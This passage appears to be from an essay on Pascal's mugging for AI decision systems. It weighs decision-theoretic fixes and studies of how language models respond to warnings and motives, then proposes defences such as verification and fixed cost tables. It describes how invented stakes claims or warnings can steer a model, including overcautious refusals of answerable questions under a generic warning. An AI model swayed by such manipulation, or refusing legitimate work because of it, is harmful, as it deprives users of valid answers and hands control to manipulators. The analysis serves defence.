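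Smaller numbers don't cause this trouble. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold 10^80 centuries of life and that it depends on the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. He puts the starting probability of being one of those people at around 10^−68. Overcoming that would take about 226 bits of evidence, and he estimates that the eyes send the brain a megabit every second.

An agent with the penalty also behaves strangely once it has seen some evidence. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger's story is true, the agent's credence rises from 1/N to a billion/N. It now expects to save a billion lives on average, so it pays, while remaining almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky is uneasy about this. But the penalty is useful against manipulation, because the agent's response depends on how good the evidence is, and the mugger gains nothing by claiming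 that more lives are at stake.

A credence of exactly 1/N is still too high to solve the problem, because the agent expects to save one life for its five dollars. If the mugger agrees to save a five-hundredth as many people for a penny, the agent expects to save one life for a penny. If it considers infinitely many possible values of N and each adds about one life, the total is again infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the penalty for long descriptions. He calls this his best current idea and says the problem is wide open.

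### Capping utility, ignoring tiny probabilities, or paying up

An agent could instead limit how bad it considers any outcome. Suppose the agent with a credence of 0.97 never counts the loss from an error as more than 400. If it gives the sender's claim a credence of 0.05, the expected loss from an error can't exceed 0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 9 = 28.55, so it acts no matter how large a number the sender names. De Blanc thinks bounding utility may be the simplest solution.

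The main drawback is that the agent underweights real disasters whose losses exceed the cap. Suppose an error really would cause a loss of 10,000 and the agent's credence that the medicine is safe is 0.999. The expected value of recommending it is 0.999 − 0.001 × 10,000, or about −9, so the agent should abstain. With a cap of 400, it calculates 0.999 − 0.4 = 0.599 and recommends the medicine.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of weighing tiny probabilities of enormous values has unwelcome consequences. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the man has less than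 one chance in 10^21 of surviving the night.

He can turn down some swap, however much longer the new ticket would let him live, or accept that a ticket that will almost certainly give him nothing is better than a certain year of life. Otherwise, he has to say that every swap improves his position but the final ticket is no better than the original. An agent with bounded utility refuses a swap when the extra years add hardly any value. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible for harms, since another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less because many others came before it. They also point out that bounded utility can make the best choice depend on distant events that the agent can't affect. For example, if value has an upper limit, how much another happy life adds may depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt.

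Some philosophers propose treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. With a cut-off of one in a million, Pascal would ignore his one-in-10-quadrillion chance and keep his wallet. But suppose a medical system advises ten million patients, each of whom faces a one-in-two-million risk of death. If it ignores that risk every time, an average of five people will die from it.

The cut-off also gives less protection than it seems to. If the dying man otherwise maximises his expected years of life, he accepts the devil's first 13,808 swaps and refuses the next, which would take his chance of surviving the night below one in a million. He'll still almost certainly die that night. And no sensible cut-off would exclude the 5% credence that stopped the agent from recommending the medicine.

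The remaining option is to accept the conclusion. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain. In one of his cases, a donor can spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria or to fund speculative research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. On Wilkinson's view, the research is the better choice even if that chance is one in 10^100. He admits that this is counterintuitive, but doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. He cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on a fingerprint match when the chance of a false match is one in 100 as when it is one in a million. He also argues that theories that avoid the conclusion have worse implications, including the dependence on ancient Egypt. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, likewise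 argues that the intuitions against such gambles are untenable in their full generality.

Under Wilkinson's thesis, the recommended choice can be one that is almost certain to fail, and the danger for an AI system is that strangers would pick that choice for it by claiming high stakes. But the thesis concerns how to rank gambles whose probabilities are given, so someone who accepts it can still deny that a stranger's promise to save N lives deserves a credence anywhere near 1/N.

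### How language models respond to warnings and motives

Language models often become more cautious when a prompt stresses the consequences of a mistake. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested three models on questions about pictures and documents. They altered about half the questions to make them unanswerable, for instance by hiding part of a diagram. In one condition, they added a clause describing consequences for wrong answers and urging the model to abstain when unsure. The table gives results for the 553 science questions.

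| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, without and with the warning | Answerable questions answered correctly, without and with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% → 41.7% | 60.7% → 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% → 37.2% | 68.3% → 61.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 4.0% → 18.2% | 50.0% → 47.3% |

The warning contained no information about any particular question. It helped here because the models otherwise answered far too often, but GPT-5's overall abstention rate implies that it also declined roughly a tenth of the questions it could have answered, up from about 1%. A user who wanted a model to withhold a correct answer might succeed by inventing a warning.

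The threatened consequences may not explain the whole effect. When Madhusudhan and colleagues left out the warning but asked GPT-5 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model declined 39.0% of the unanswerable questions, slightly more than with the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose less, to 26.6%. The warning also had less influence when one copy of GPT-5 answered and another reviewed the answer. The pair declined 61.7% of the unanswerable questions without the warning and 64.0% with it, but answered fewer of the answerable ones correctly than GPT-5 alone did.

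The models in RiskEval, by contrast, hardly changed their behaviour when the penalty for an error rose from 0.1 points to 100. The two experiments used different tasks and mostly different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a strongly worded warning can affect a model more than a large number does. Such a model would be easy to stop with a plea, even though exaggerating the numerical stakes would have little effect on it.

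A good defence against a false plea is to ask what the speaker stands to gain. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. Each model then saw another player's number, presented either as deliberate advice or as an answer the model had secretly observed. Like people, both models moved further towards the secretly observed answers than towards the advice. They were also more influenced when the players were cooperating than when they were competing.

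In a second experiment, language models judged financial products, property and medical treatments recommended by 16 speakers, who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they would earn. Wu and colleagues compared the judgements with a mathematical model of a rational listener, in which a speaker gives weight λ to the listener's reward and 1 − λ to their own. A selfish speaker with a large commission should therefore have little influence. The correlation was above 0.78 for language models that answer directly, but between 0.32 and 0.72 for those that reason at length first.

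The language models did much worse on 300 real sponsored adverts from YouTube videos, where the correlation was below 0.2. A prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the correlation substantially. A false stakes claim is more like the adverts than the tidy experiment, since the sender won't state his motive and may surround the claim with other details. Wu and colleagues didn't test stakes claims themselves, and more capable models have appeared since.

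### Checking the claim

The most direct defence is to verify the claim. Suppose the agent with a credence of 0.97 can find out for certain whether an error would be as bad as the sender says, and gives that claim a credence of 5%. If the claim is false, an error loses 9, so recommending the medicine is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 9 = 0.70. If the claim is true, the agent abstains and gets 0. The expected value with the check is therefore 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665.

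Without the check, the system can expect 0.565 after a claim of 99, because it still recommends the medicine, and 0 after a claim of a million, because it abstains. The check is worth 0.10 in the first case and 0.665 in the second, so a system should be most willing to check the claims that would change its decision. Senders can exploit this too, by insisting that there is no time to check or by sending so many false alarms that the staff checking them can't keep up.

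When nobody can check a claim that the stakes are high, the system can treat it as testimony and consider how often people make such claims when they are false. Suppose that 1% of cases involve unusually high stakes, and that users claim this in 90% of those cases and in 1% of the others. The claim is then true 48% of the time. If people learn that the claim gets results, and 20% of users in ordinary cases start making it, it is true only about 4% of the time. An agent that gives in to such claims therefore makes future ones more common and less believable.

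A larger claimed harm should also usually make the system more suspicious, just as Pascal trusted the offer of 20,000 livres less than the offer of 100. Honest users can report only the harms they face, and very few face one a million times worse than a rash, but a liar can choose any figure. Ordinary testimony doesn't guarantee that credence will fall as fast as 1/N, however, so this defence works best together with a limit on how far an unverified claim can move the decision.

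Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend advising Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. This is sensible for the same reason that a planner should be wary of the best-looking of a hundred plans. An estimate that is enormous because of one unverified number is probably too high.

A system shouldn't reject a claim merely because the stakes it describes are high. Yudkowsky complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal that mentions high stakes, although the original problem also required a tiny probability. A system that rejected only absurd stories would miss some muggings. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* doesn't rely on magic. He argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic, though tiny, chances that everyday actions will affect it.

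The most reliable defence for a system with a fixed job is to take the stakes from a source that whoever writes to it can't alter. A hospital, for example, can keep a table of how bad each kind of error is, from which the system calculates its thresholds. If a user writes that the patient nearly died after taking penicillin, the system should treat this as evidence about her allergy, but it should not change its threshold because he says an error would be a million times worse than the table indicates.

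The table won't cover everything, and sometimes only the user will know about a real emergency. The system can then pass the case to a doctor. Withholding the medicine whenever someone raises an alarm would be worse, because the patient may need it and a malicious sender may want the treatment stopped.

### Claims that little is at stake

A sender can also understate the stakes by falsely saying that the case is an exercise or that someone else will catch any mistake. Suppose a wrong recommendation really has a value of −99, so an agent with a credence of 0.97 should abstain. If the sender persuades the agent that the value is −1, the threshold falls to 0.50 and the agent recommends the medicine, for an expected value of 0.97 − 0.03 × 99 = −2.

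The agent holds back only if it still has a credence of at least 32% that an error would cost 99. If an error might cost a million, a credence of about one in 32,000 is enough. The arithmetic that makes an agent vulnerable to exaggeration thus protects it when someone plays down a possible catastrophe. The cap of 400, which kept exaggerated claims from stopping the agent, weakens this protection, because the agent would then need a credence of about 8% that an error could be catastrophic. Taking the costs from the hospital's table guards against both kinds of false claim, provided the sender can't also persuade the system to use a different table.
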